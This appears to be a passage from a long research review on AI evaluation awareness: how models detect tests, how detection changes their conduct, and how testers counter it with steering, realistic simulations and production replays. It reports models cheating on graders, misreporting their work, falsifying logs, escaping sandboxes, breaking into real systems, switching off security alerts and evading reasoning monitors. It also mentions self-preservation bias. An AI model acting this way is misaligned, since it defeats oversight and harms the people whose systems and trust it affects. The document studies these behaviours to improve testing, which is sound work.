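| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of awareness connected to a concrete choice | 43% |

The Astra figure comes from Forkast. Each row measures something different, so together they don't show a trend. The last row has the strictest definition because it excludes a model that noticed the test and carried on regardless.

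Comparisons that use the same measure are more informative. For the measure used on Mythos 5.2, a judge scores the internal evidence of test awareness in each transcript from 1 to 10, and the published figure is the share of transcripts that score 6 or more. cheema reports that this share was 32 percent for Claude Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5, so the jump to 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 is larger than the earlier steps. The figure doesn't measure how often a model recognised a test, because scores from 2 to 5 cover clear awareness that did not affect anything as well as weak evidence. cheema also finds the card's wording on this point confusing.

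Claude Fable 5.2 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. Both voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. In its system card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use.

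OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and that, in some tests, it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI had already said that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Forkast notes that monitoring based only on the model's actions had improved. If models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor, finding few stated suspicions of being tested will be weaker evidence that the models don't have them.

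All these rates are for tests, so they can't show whether a model is good at spotting tests or just suspicious of everyone. peralice originally called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid" in the title of a post, then changed the title because the description might not be true.

### Where recognition comes from

Models have some of this ability before they are trained to be assistants. Heidari and colleagues studied versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. Their probe already separated tests from real messages in the version that had only learned to predict text, which makes sense if that text included benchmark questions and discussions of how to test AI. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and then stayed about the same. Mentions of being tested also became more common at the fine-tuning stage, rising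 from 0.5 to 3.7 percent of answers in the smaller of the two Olmo models.

Reinforcement learning can make a model say much more often that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of the training of the company's o3 model. This part was meant to make the model more capable, came before any safety or alignment training, and contained no alignment tasks. Even so, the share of alignment tests in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not started saying this on every test.

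Metagaming, the broader habit of reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, increased on both kinds of test. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, when given an impossible programming task, o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. Training would encourage this because a model that works out what the grader checks can often score higher. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think such reasoning may be useful enough in general for heavy training to keep producing it.

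In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't mentioning graders more just because it was writing more. Incentives also affected how often the model referred to being evaluated. In another test, the model learned that a high score would stop its release, and these references increased during training. They did not increase when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would stop its release.

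The model's vocabulary also changed, which made its reasoning harder to search. It increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, and it used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or testing. The researchers had to read extensively by hand to find these terms, which a search for only the word "test" would have missed.

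Later alignment training did not reliably remove metagaming. Between the end of capabilities training and the released model, it fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent in the impossible programming task, and it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent in the test about blocking release. In the log test it dropped from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misconduct almost disappeared too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model started behaving well for better reasons or only stopped writing about graders.

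### Taking real use for a test

Models also mistake real use for tests. The coding sessions that Li and colleagues used to measure the writer's influence were all real, yet on average the models rated them about halfway between real and test. The AUROC doesn't show this, because a model can rank transcripts in nearly the right order and still call far too many of them tests.

In ordinary use, even a fairly accurate model would be wrong most of the times it classified a session as a test, because real sessions are much more common. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a test, and a model correctly identifies 80 percent of tests but mistakes 10 percent of real sessions for tests. In 100,000 sessions, it will correctly identify 80 tests and mistake 9,990 real sessions for tests, so fewer than one in a hundred of the sessions it classifies as tests will be tests. A model could avoid most of these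 errors by requiring much stronger evidence before classifying a session as a test, but it gets little practice at this in reinforcement learning, where almost everything it does is graded.

Models voice such suspicions far less often in real use than these ratings suggest. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01 percent of a sample of its employees' conversations with Codex, its coding assistant, and in about 0.03 percent of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. These figures include only cases that an automatic filter flagged and a person then confirmed, and the filter may have missed others. The model did not show that it knew it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

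A rate this low suggests that a stated suspicion is fairly good evidence of a test. If a single model said it was being tested in 20.6 percent of tests and 0.03 percent of real interactions, its statements alone would give a detection margin of about 0.21. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different models and count different things. A margin of 0.21 is also well below the margin of at least 0.53 implied by the best AUROC in EvalDetectBench, which fits with models being able to recognise many more tests than they mention.

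A mistake about whether something is real can do more harm than a wrong label on a transcript. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. A model that thought it was being tested would have been right, but it could still have mistaken the organisations' computers for part of the test. The break-ins alone don't show that this happened, because a model could also have attacked systems it knew were real.

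Such a case doesn't fit neatly into either of the benchmarks' categories. In EvalDetectBench, models classify transcripts as coming from a test or from real use, and these sessions would count as tests. A model could classify every transcript correctly and still be unable to tell whether the computer it was about to attack belonged to anyone.

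## Does recognising a test change what models do?

Finding out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is harder than finding out whether the model recognises the test, because researchers need to know what the model would have done if it had not suspected one. Most experiments give a model the same task twice and change only what it is likely to believe, by adding a line to its instructions or editing its written reasoning. Any difference between the two runs must then come from the change in wording, but both runs are tests, so neither shows how the model behaves with real users. Researchers can instead compare a test with similar moments in real use. This measures the difference developers care about, but the cause of that difference is less certain.

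### Better conduct in tests

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues edited the written reasoning of models that had a chance to act covertly (to break a rule and hide it). The models acted covertly more often when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning, and less often when they added such remarks. The situation stayed the same throughout, so this is good evidence that what a model writes about being tested can affect what it does next.

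Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something similar with harmful requests in *Evaluation Faking*. They gave 17 models 313 forbidden prompts, each wrapped in a role-play meant to get around the model's refusals. They repeated this under eight set-ups that varied the hints about testing. One gave no hints, and another told the model that it was being evaluated, on what theme and with what possible consequences. Others gave the model a memory of five ordinary conversations or of its five latest test exchanges. This produced 42,568 responses, and a second model checked whether the reasoning mentioned a test. Across models and set-ups, safe answers tended to be more common where the reasoning mentioned a test more often.

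To test whether recognising an evaluation causes safer answers, the researchers started each model's reasoning with a fixed statement that this was an evaluation. Without any other hints, the share of safe answers rose by an average of 33 percentage points, and in QwQ-32B it rose from 9 to 98 percent. The average rise was still 28 points when the models had a memory of ordinary conversations and instructions suggesting that nobody was testing them.

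These numbers probably overstate how much a model's own suspicions matter. When a model's reasoning about a forbidden request opens with a remark about evaluation, the model is already considering how its answer might be judged, which could lead it to refuse whether or not it believes the remark. Feng and colleagues' work on the same model, QwQ-32B, supports this reading, since the loss of spontaneous mentions of testing explained only 4 to 10 percent of the drop in refusals. The two results are compatible because making a model mention testing can have a much larger effect than stopping it from doing so.

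A model can also give an unsafe answer even when its reasoning favours a safer one. Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94.4 percent of the cases where its reasoning had leaned towards refusing.

The experiment that peralice ran on Claude Fable 5.2 is closer to the long tasks that developers now worry about. It used a honeypot, a test built around a tempting chance to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt cut cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs. Four days earlier, peralice had written that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are in a test.

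Other results in the same post suggest that Fable 5.2 behaves best when it might suspect a trap. On a set of honeypots that peralice is still developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task that had exploitable flaws and wasn't a honeypot, it cheated. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

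The work took only a couple of days, which is one reason for caution. Because each measurement was expensive, peralice tried only the most informative change of wording from the earlier post, in one very obvious honeypot, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tests. A comment by a reader, Tim Hua, also made peralice doubt the post's original title.

Cheating was also hard to count. At first, peralice thought the automatic graders had wrongly flagged some runs in the larger set of honeypots, because Fable 5.2's account of its work was convincing. Looking more closely, peralice found that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and that the difference mattered. A lower cheating rate could therefore partly reflect better concealment.

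### Worse conduct in tests

Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real use and found the opposite. They studied agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. For example, an agent tidying a database might find a note to leave one table alone. They compared how often models respected warnings in a safety test and at comparable moments in de-identified records from OpenAI's Codex.

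All six models did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on the study, reports differences of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. OpenAI calls the result somewhat surprising, given the intuition that models behave better when they know they are being tested. A developer who relied on the test alone would have thought these agents more reckless than they were, much as a shelter's test can make a dog look worse than it is at home.

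According to Infobae, the models wrote about being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test attempts, but in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases. Even 4.6 percent is far above the 0.01 percent that OpenAI confirmed in its employees' Codex conversations, but a session in which an agent runs into a warning may look more like a test than most sessions do.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. Models succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when they correctly inferred that the aim was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8 percent when they guessed the opposite aim, resisting prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, hoping the agent will obey them. An agent that expects this attack has a good reason to ignore an unexpected notice telling it to stop, so it could fail the test by trying to be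 safe.

The guess may not explain the difference between these two success rates, because a model that skims a warning might both misjudge the test and ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment with correct and incorrect aims is better evidence. They chose which aim to tell each agent, and success still moved in opposite directions.

Wrong guesses may still not explain the whole gap. Overall, 46.1 percent of attempts succeeded, and the rate would have been 15.2 points higher if every attempt had succeeded as often as those with a correct guess. That increase would close the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. However, the model with the largest gap may have guessed wrong more often than average. Hsu and Arnesen did find the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong aim.

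Recognising a test probably wasn't the only reason the models did worse in it. Judging by what the models wrote, the highest rate of suspicion was 83.7 percent in the test and the lowest was 4.6 percent in real use, so no model can have suspected a test more than 79.1 percentage points more often in the test than in real use. For suspicion alone to produce the 37.4-point gap, a model would have to respect warnings at least 47 points less often when it suspected a test than when it didn't. With an effect that strong, telling agents they were in an evaluation should have lowered their success, but Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change.

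This finding is weaker evidence against recognition as the main cause than it first appears, because most of the agents probably suspected a test already. If 57 to 84 percent did so without a hint, the announcement could change the minds of only the other 16 to 43 percent. Even if it lowered their success by as much as 47 points, overall success would fall by only about 8 to 20 points, and a small experiment could easily miss a fall of 8.

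The gap could also come from the tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they could match tests with real cases only approximately. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret, or stood more directly in the way of finishing the task, models would respect them less often even if they didn't suspect a test. Finding a gap in the same direction for all six models doesn't rule this out, because they all took the same test.

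The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an August 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic that shows more directly how expecting a grade can make a model behave worse. After the attack on Hugging Face, the researchers wanted to know how a model is affected by malformed training tasks, such as ones it can't complete honestly. They trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst such tasks they could find.

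Hacker Opus cheated on benchmarks in dozens of ways, and it hacked when the researchers simulated the conditions that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. But it did no worse than the regular model on alignment tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape onto the open internet when someone tried to persuade it to. The researchers could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and placing a grader in plain view.

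Qi and colleagues deliberately taught a model to cheat when it expected to be graded. If a tester had announced the test, the model would have seemed far more dangerous than it would to an ordinary user. The experiment shows that a model can behave well with users and badly when it expects a grade, but it doesn't show how many released models do so.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects that released models have a milder form of the same split. According to Astral Codex Ten, nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. Reflexes are habits, such as a clickbait writing style, that carry over from graded training to ordinary use and persist even after a user has repeatedly asked the model to stop. Goal-seeking means working out a plan to get a high score. Nostalgebraist thinks this mostly doesn't carry over, because a plan such as hacking another company's computers is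 rarely useful outside a benchmark.

If that is right, tests give a fair picture of a model's bad habits but exaggerate how often users will meet elaborate cheating. However, the evidence is mostly nostalgebraist's daily use of two models, and one person could easily miss something rare. Other users of the same models say the models cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes instead between kinds of grader. As Astral Codex Ten understands him, models cheat outright against automatic graders, which they can hack, but treat people more like graders with looser criteria and try to flatter or impress them. On that view, misconduct in ordinary use would be subtler than in tests, but not necessarily rarer.

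### Little or no change

The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. This rules out an effect as large as Fable 5.2's, but not a small one. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, a tester would need about 2,400 runs of each wording to detect a four-point difference reliably, which is a lot for a test that peralice found expensive to run.

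*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer. In one experiment, 35 models received harmful requests in their original wording and in four other framings. Of the 140 comparisons with the original wording, 21 showed a significant difference.

The other 119 comparisons are weak evidence that nothing changed. A judge model scored 19,775 responses, or 113 for each model in each framing. After correction for the number of comparisons, a difference would count as significant only if a model changed its answer to roughly 8 percent of the requests, all in the same direction, so many smaller effects could have gone undetected. The results also depended heavily on the scoring method, since a keyword search of the responses found only one significant difference.

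On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the harmful requests in their original wording, 13.2 percent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 percent when it said that the situation was real. Both statements seem to have made the models more careful, and to a similar degree, so the lower compliance with the grader prompt may not mean that the models behave better in tests.

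Comparing only the grader framing with the original wording would have made the whole 4.8-point fall look like an effect of test awareness. The result for Fable 5.2 has the same problem, because the model might also have cheated less after a line saying that a real customer was going to use its code.

Nayan and colleagues describe benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds on how safely a model will behave after testing. Their comparison of framings doesn't support this claim, because the models behaved more safely when told that the situation was real than they did with the benchmark's own wording. But the comparison doesn't refute the claim either, because real users rarely say that they are real.

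Telling a model that a situation is imaginary can have a different effect. In another of the experiments, one small model answered 2,587 requests twice, once framed as real and once as hypothetical. It refused outright 16.5 percent of the time in the real framing and 10.7 percent in the hypothetical one. Compliance barely rose, from 11.2 to 11.4 percent, because ambiguous answers replaced most of the missing refusals. Some of the 35 models reacted far more strongly. Qwen2-7B's compliance rose by 30 points under a hypothetical framing. A model that believed a test was only a simulation might react in the same way.

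The researchers also tested 15 correlations between the results of their different experiments, and only one was significant. Models that were better at telling tests from real use tended to be less resistant to framing (a correlation of −0.79). A high recognition score may therefore mean that a model is easily influenced by what a prompt says about its situation, but it doesn't indicate whether the influence will be good or bad.

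### What the model thinks the test measures

Hsu and Arnesen's six models failed more often in the test than in real sessions. A tester therefore can't assume that recognising a test makes a model look better than it is, or treat the rate of misconduct in a test as a minimum for real use. A developer who did might delay a model that is safer than it looks, or retrain it to fix a fault that users would rarely see.

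Most of these results would make sense if models shift their behaviour towards whatever they think a test rewards. When a chatbot gets a plainly forbidden request in what looks like a safety test, the tester obviously wants to see whether it refuses. The line in peralice's experiment described the test to Fable 5.2 as a benchmark of agent behaviour, which hints that cheating would count against it. Hacker Opus had learned that graders reward getting the task done by any means. The agents that ignored warnings often thought they were supposed to resist manipulation.

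This explanation can be made to fit almost any result, so it should be tested with predictions made in advance. A tester could do this with peralice's honeypot by replacing the added line with one saying that the benchmark measures how many tasks agents complete. If Fable 5.2 reacts to recognition alone, it should still cheat in about 7 percent of runs, but if it reacts to the stated aim, it should cheat in about 34 percent, the rate without any added line, or more. By the formula, telling these rates apart would take only about 31 runs of each wording. A third version, saying that a customer will use the code, would show whether any mention of consequences has the same effect.

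Guesses about a test's aim can also change from one model to the next. Suppose that every attempt in Hsu and Arnesen's test had guessed either the correct aim or the opposite one. To get the overall success rate of 46.1 percent, about 61 percent of the guesses would have to be correct. If the next model guessed correctly 80 percent of the time and was otherwise the same, its score would be

0.80 × 61.3 + 0.20 × 22.8 = 53.6 percent

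The new model does 7.5 points better on the test, even though it might treat warnings in real use exactly as the old one did. Testers would miss the reason if they recorded only whether a model mentioned a test, and not what it thought the test was for.

### Ranking models with a biased test

A biased test can still show which models do better. OpenAI reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, but those that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

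Suppose that model A does better than model B in the test. Each model's success rate in real use is its test score plus its own gap, so

A's lead in real use = A's lead in the test + (A's gap − B's gap)

A gap that both models share cancels out, however large it is, but if their gaps differ, A's lead may grow, shrink or reverse. The gaps in Hsu and Arnesen's study ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 points, so the gaps of any two models differed by at most 27.2 points. If one of the six models led another by more than that in the test, it must also have led in real use, but a smaller lead might not have held.

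The test puts models in the right order more often when they really differ more, so it is much better at separating good models from bad ones than at choosing between two good ones. Six gaps that span 27.2 points probably have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Suppose the models' success rates in real use have a standard deviation of 15 points and are unrelated to the gaps. If both follow a bell curve, the correlation between test scores and real use is 15/√(15² + 11²), or about 0.81, and the test orders about 80 percent of pairs correctly. If the standard deviation of the success rates is only 5 points, the test orders about 64 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

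Six models are also too few to show convincingly that the ranking holds. With only six, the two rankings must match almost perfectly (a rank correlation of nearly 0.9) for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The fox breeders in Siberia only needed to rank their foxes, and didn't need to know how often one would bite someone outside the farm. A developer choosing between two versions of a model is in much the same position. But to decide whether to release one, the developer also needs to know how often it will misbehave, because the better of two versions may still not be safe enough.

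Rankings are least reliable when models react differently to being tested, and successive versions of a model can differ in this way. In peralice's honeypot, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 with or without the added line, but the gap was 23 points without the line and 46 with it. A hypothetical third model that cheated in 20 percent of runs with or without the line would rank ahead of Fable 5.2 in one version of the test and behind it in the other.

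Anthropic's published results for three recent models allow a rough check on whether growing awareness explains improving scores. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep an agent from reaching anything outside it. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The awareness figures come from Anthropic's separate behavioural audits, as reported by cheema.

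| Model | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice | Sandbox scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Nearly all of the drop in the sandbox results came between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, whose awareness scores differ by one point. Awareness then rose by seven points while the sandbox results barely moved, though at 3.3 percent they had little room left to fall. This suggests that Opus 5.5 really is less inclined to escape than Mythos 5.1, because if awareness were the main reason for the improvement, the largest drop should have come with the largest rise in awareness. But the two columns come from different tests, and Opus 5.5 might be better than Mythos 5.1 at recognising sandbox tests in particular.

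## Can testers remove the recognition or correct for it?

A tester who can't hide a test from a model can still do things that no animal tester can. The tester can alter the model's internal activity while it runs, have it take over a real coding session halfway through, or train two copies of it to hold opposite beliefs. On the middle view, most of the remaining advantage of testing models over animals comes from methods like these, and less comes from watching how a model behaves in a staged scene.

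OpenAI's approach to measuring alignment is close to this view. It combines fixed tests for known faults, observation of models at work, and searches by auditor agents, which are AI systems given a large computing budget to find ways to make a model misbehave. An auditor changes the task or its surroundings, sees how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

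Anthropic also checks behavioural tests against readings of its models' internal activity. In the system card that *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, the company reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model doesn't always voice, and introduces more detailed ways to measure this awareness. Heidari and colleagues mention that at least one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

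### Suppressing the recognition

If a model represents "this is a test" in its internal activity, a tester may be able to weaken that representation and see what the model does without it. The tester finds a direction in that activity that corresponds to the representation, as Heidari and colleagues did for their probe, and adds or subtracts it while the model works. Researchers call this steering. The prompt pairs for that probe came from Hua and colleagues, and other researchers have since copied their 2025 method of suppressing such a direction.

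Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, derived their direction from the models' reasoning. Three open models answered 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair mentioned a plausible website or organisation, and the other mentioned an obviously invented one, such as a web address containing the word "mock". A judge model picked out passages of reasoning about whether the model was being tested. The researchers then trained a probe that separated these from passages about the task itself with 93 to 95 percent accuracy. They found the 800 rows of the model's weights that pointed most nearly in the probe's direction, then subtracted the direction from those rows to suppress awareness or added it to increase awareness.

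The edit reduced signs of awareness from between 12 and 23 percent of answers to between 1 and 6 percent on new requests from the same collection. It eliminated them on a sample from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. But the judge found no significant change in how often the models carried out the requests in either set.

Abdelnabi and Salem thought the judge might be missing partial compliance, so they wrote about 150 tasks in which compliance was easy to count. Each task asked the model to use a document tool for something harmful, such as forging a university transcript. When the tasks named real universities, the models complied this often:

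| Model | Unedited | Awareness suppressed | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 9% | 28% |

Only Qwen3's results fit the fear that test awareness hides misconduct. Its compliance doubled under suppression, and with 150 tasks that change is too large to attribute to chance. The other two models complied slightly less often, but chance could explain both decreases. However, QwQ's compliance also fell from 70 to 53 percent when the tasks named an invented "Test University", and that drop is harder to attribute to chance.

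That result for QwQ seems to conflict with the work of Feng and colleagues, who also made the same model almost stop mentioning tests and found that it refused fewer harmful requests. The tests were different, so both results may be right. But if two ways of suppressing the mentions can change compliance in opposite directions, at least one of them probably does something besides removing awareness.

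Pushing a model's activity hard enough in any direction will change what it does. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty answers when pushed at some strengths, and a gentler push might impair a model's judgement even if it still answers. Abdelnabi and Salem allowed edits up to five times as strong for suppressing awareness as for increasing it, and their main results include no comparison with an equally strong edit in a random direction.

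Nayan and colleagues compared steering along the learned direction with steering along random directions of matching size in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. On three tasks, the learned direction changed the model's behaviour while the random ones did not, and the model's accuracy on general tasks fell only modestly. The evidence was weaker for recognition itself. At one setting, the model's AUROC for telling tests from real use was 0.55 with the learned direction and 0.69 with a random one. At another, the figures were 0.60 and 0.61, so the learned direction had hardly more effect there than a random one.

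A tester can also steer a model to increase its awareness. If awareness controls a behaviour, this should have the opposite effect to suppressing it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on a measure of how strongly models favour their own survival. In Qwen3-30B, steering in either direction lowered the rate, from 33 percent to 22 percent in one direction and 27 percent in the other, which looks more like noise or general disturbance than an effect of awareness. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, suppressing awareness changed almost nothing, while increasing it lowered the rate from 57 to 40 percent. This makes more sense, because words suggesting awareness had appeared in only 0.8 percent of that model's answers, so there was little to suppress.

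Developers have steered much larger models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers found features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, and that became active more often as training went on. The researchers made the model mention tests less often by steering along these features and along the contrast between calling a scenario fictional and calling it real.

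For Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever sets the model up. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two explanations from the company. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises a request for misuse, in which case it would also do this when the request came from a real criminal. thezvi comments that this shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to suppress the awareness while the model responds to real, de-identified attempts at misuse. If it became more helpful with those too, that would support the second explanation, though the tester would still have to check that suppression hadn't damaged the model.

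Anthropic also found that steering Opus 4.6 reduced its stated awareness of being tested but had little effect on its unstated awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem counted only what their models wrote, so despite the near-zero rates in their experiment, the models could still have recognized the tests without saying so.

Suppressing a model's awareness of tests can still be informative when the model behaves well. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made Claude Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with its awareness suppressed, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. If the suppression worked, awareness of tests can't fully explain the newer model's better scores.

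It might be simpler to tell the model that it isn't being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a marker more often when the prompt describes the scenario as an evaluation. Adding a line that denied this cut the marker almost to zero and worked better than steering. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. But users rarely tell a model that they aren't testing it, so a more suspicious model could take the denial as a sign of a test.

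Even if testers removed all suspicion, they could still slightly overestimate misconduct in real use. The invented model whose 10,000 runs were worth only 35 would misbehave in 5.0 percent of trials, but it misbehaves in only 4.5 percent of real uses because it sometimes suspects a test in real use too. This error is small compared with that of the original test, which measured 1.0 percent, but it would grow if the model were often suspicious in real use.

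### Making the test look real

Testers can also try to remove the differences between the test and real use, without changing the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attempt by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research.

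The team started from Petri, an open program for testing AI models. In Petri, one AI model, the evaluator, plays the user and makes up the output of every tool the tested model calls. With little guidance, the evaluator tended to invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output. The team therefore studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends to the company's servers, and built an imitation of Claude Code for the tested model to work in.

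Souly and colleagues tested the realism of the simulated surroundings separately from that of the task. They took real Claude Code sessions from the institute's own work, summarised the purpose of each, and ran the same tasks through their simulation. They then gave models one real session and one simulated one and asked which was the test. The best of the three models tried, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 62 percent of the time, while most did worse than chance.

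Choosing correctly 62 percent of the time corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. By the formula for the detection margin, a model's behavior could differ between these simulated tasks and the real ones by at most 24 percentage points, compared with 78 for the best score in EvalDetectBench. This limit assumes that no better detector exists, and it may also be too low because models judge partly by writing style, as Li and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written all the real sessions, while each model judged simulations that it had written itself. A preference for one style could have cancelled out real clues, and might explain why some models did worse than guessing.

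The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests. The models often pointed out that the work was more sensitive and the stakes higher than in ordinary sessions. Souly and colleagues distinguish this task-driven awareness from environment-driven awareness, which comes from things like fake output. Better simulation can reduce the second kind. They argue that task-driven awareness does no harm if the same tasks turn up in deployment, because the model should be just as suspicious of them there. But companies probably don't yet give models much of the high-stakes work in these scenarios, so nobody can check whether models are as suspicious of it in deployment.

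In the sabotage scenarios, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 13 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17 percent with it, compared with 27 and 36 percent for Sonnet 4.5. An automatic grader flagged a few cases as sabotage by the four models in the study, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

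Low awareness figures from Petri are harder to interpret because its evaluator can return to an earlier point and try something else when the tested model refuses or mentions a test. A tester who keeps trying until the model stops mentioning a test may have found a more convincing scene, or only one in which the model didn't voice its suspicion. Souly and colleagues expect the second possibility to be a minor problem so far, because their evaluators made little effort to search for such scenes.

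Rewriting test questions carries a similar risk, because it can change a model's answers about whether a question is a test without removing that information from its internal activity. Nayan and colleagues reworded items until a model did worse than chance at saying whether they were tests. A probe of the same model's internal activity still classified them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

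A tester can start from a record of real use instead of imitating it. In a production replay, the developer removes identifying details from a real conversation or coding session, and a model continues it from some point. Replaying a chat is fairly simple, since the tester only needs the text so far. Replaying an agent's session also requires files and software that respond to what the agent does. OpenAI has a separate language model simulate those responses, using a snapshot of the code and the record of the original session. This lets the new agent take steps that the original did not.

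The model being tested is most likely to recognize a replay at those new steps. If it runs a check that nobody ran in the original session, the simulator has to make up the result. The simulator may report success for code that contains an obvious error, or give a file one length now and a different length ten steps later. If one simulated response in 100 contains an inconsistency that the model notices, the model will notice at least one in 63 percent of tasks with 100 responses. Keeping that figure below 10 percent would require no more than about one such error in 1,000 responses. The model might also recognize the replay from the part of the session before it begins, because another model wrote that part.

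A replay is convincing enough if it makes the model no more suspicious than the original session did, because real sessions like those in Hsu and Arnesen's study also arouse some suspicion.

OpenAI warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial. One reason may be that larger models rely less on format and more on context, as Singh and Chaudhary found. Testers therefore have to keep improving their tests, which makes it hard to compare a new model's score with an old one's. Developers can reduce this problem by running a saved copy of last year's model on this year's test, which fox breeders can't do with earlier generations that have died.

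Developers can also watch models in real use, where nothing is staged. Through such monitoring, OpenAI learned that an agent had switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. But if a failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions on average, developers need about 300,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance that it happens at least once, and their monitoring still has to catch it. The mix of users and tasks also changes from month to month, so failures may fall only because people are asking for easier things. If a safeguard blocks an action, the developer doesn't learn what the model would have done next. And OpenAI's internal sessions reflect how its own researchers work, which may differ from how other people work.

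### Changing what the model believes

Steering and realism both try to keep the model from thinking about tests. Researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research instead changed what the model believes graders want, without trying to control its thoughts about the test (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They wanted to know whether a model behaves well because its developers intend it to or because it expects a grader to reward it. Ordinary tests can't separate these motives, since a sensible grader rewards what the developers intend.

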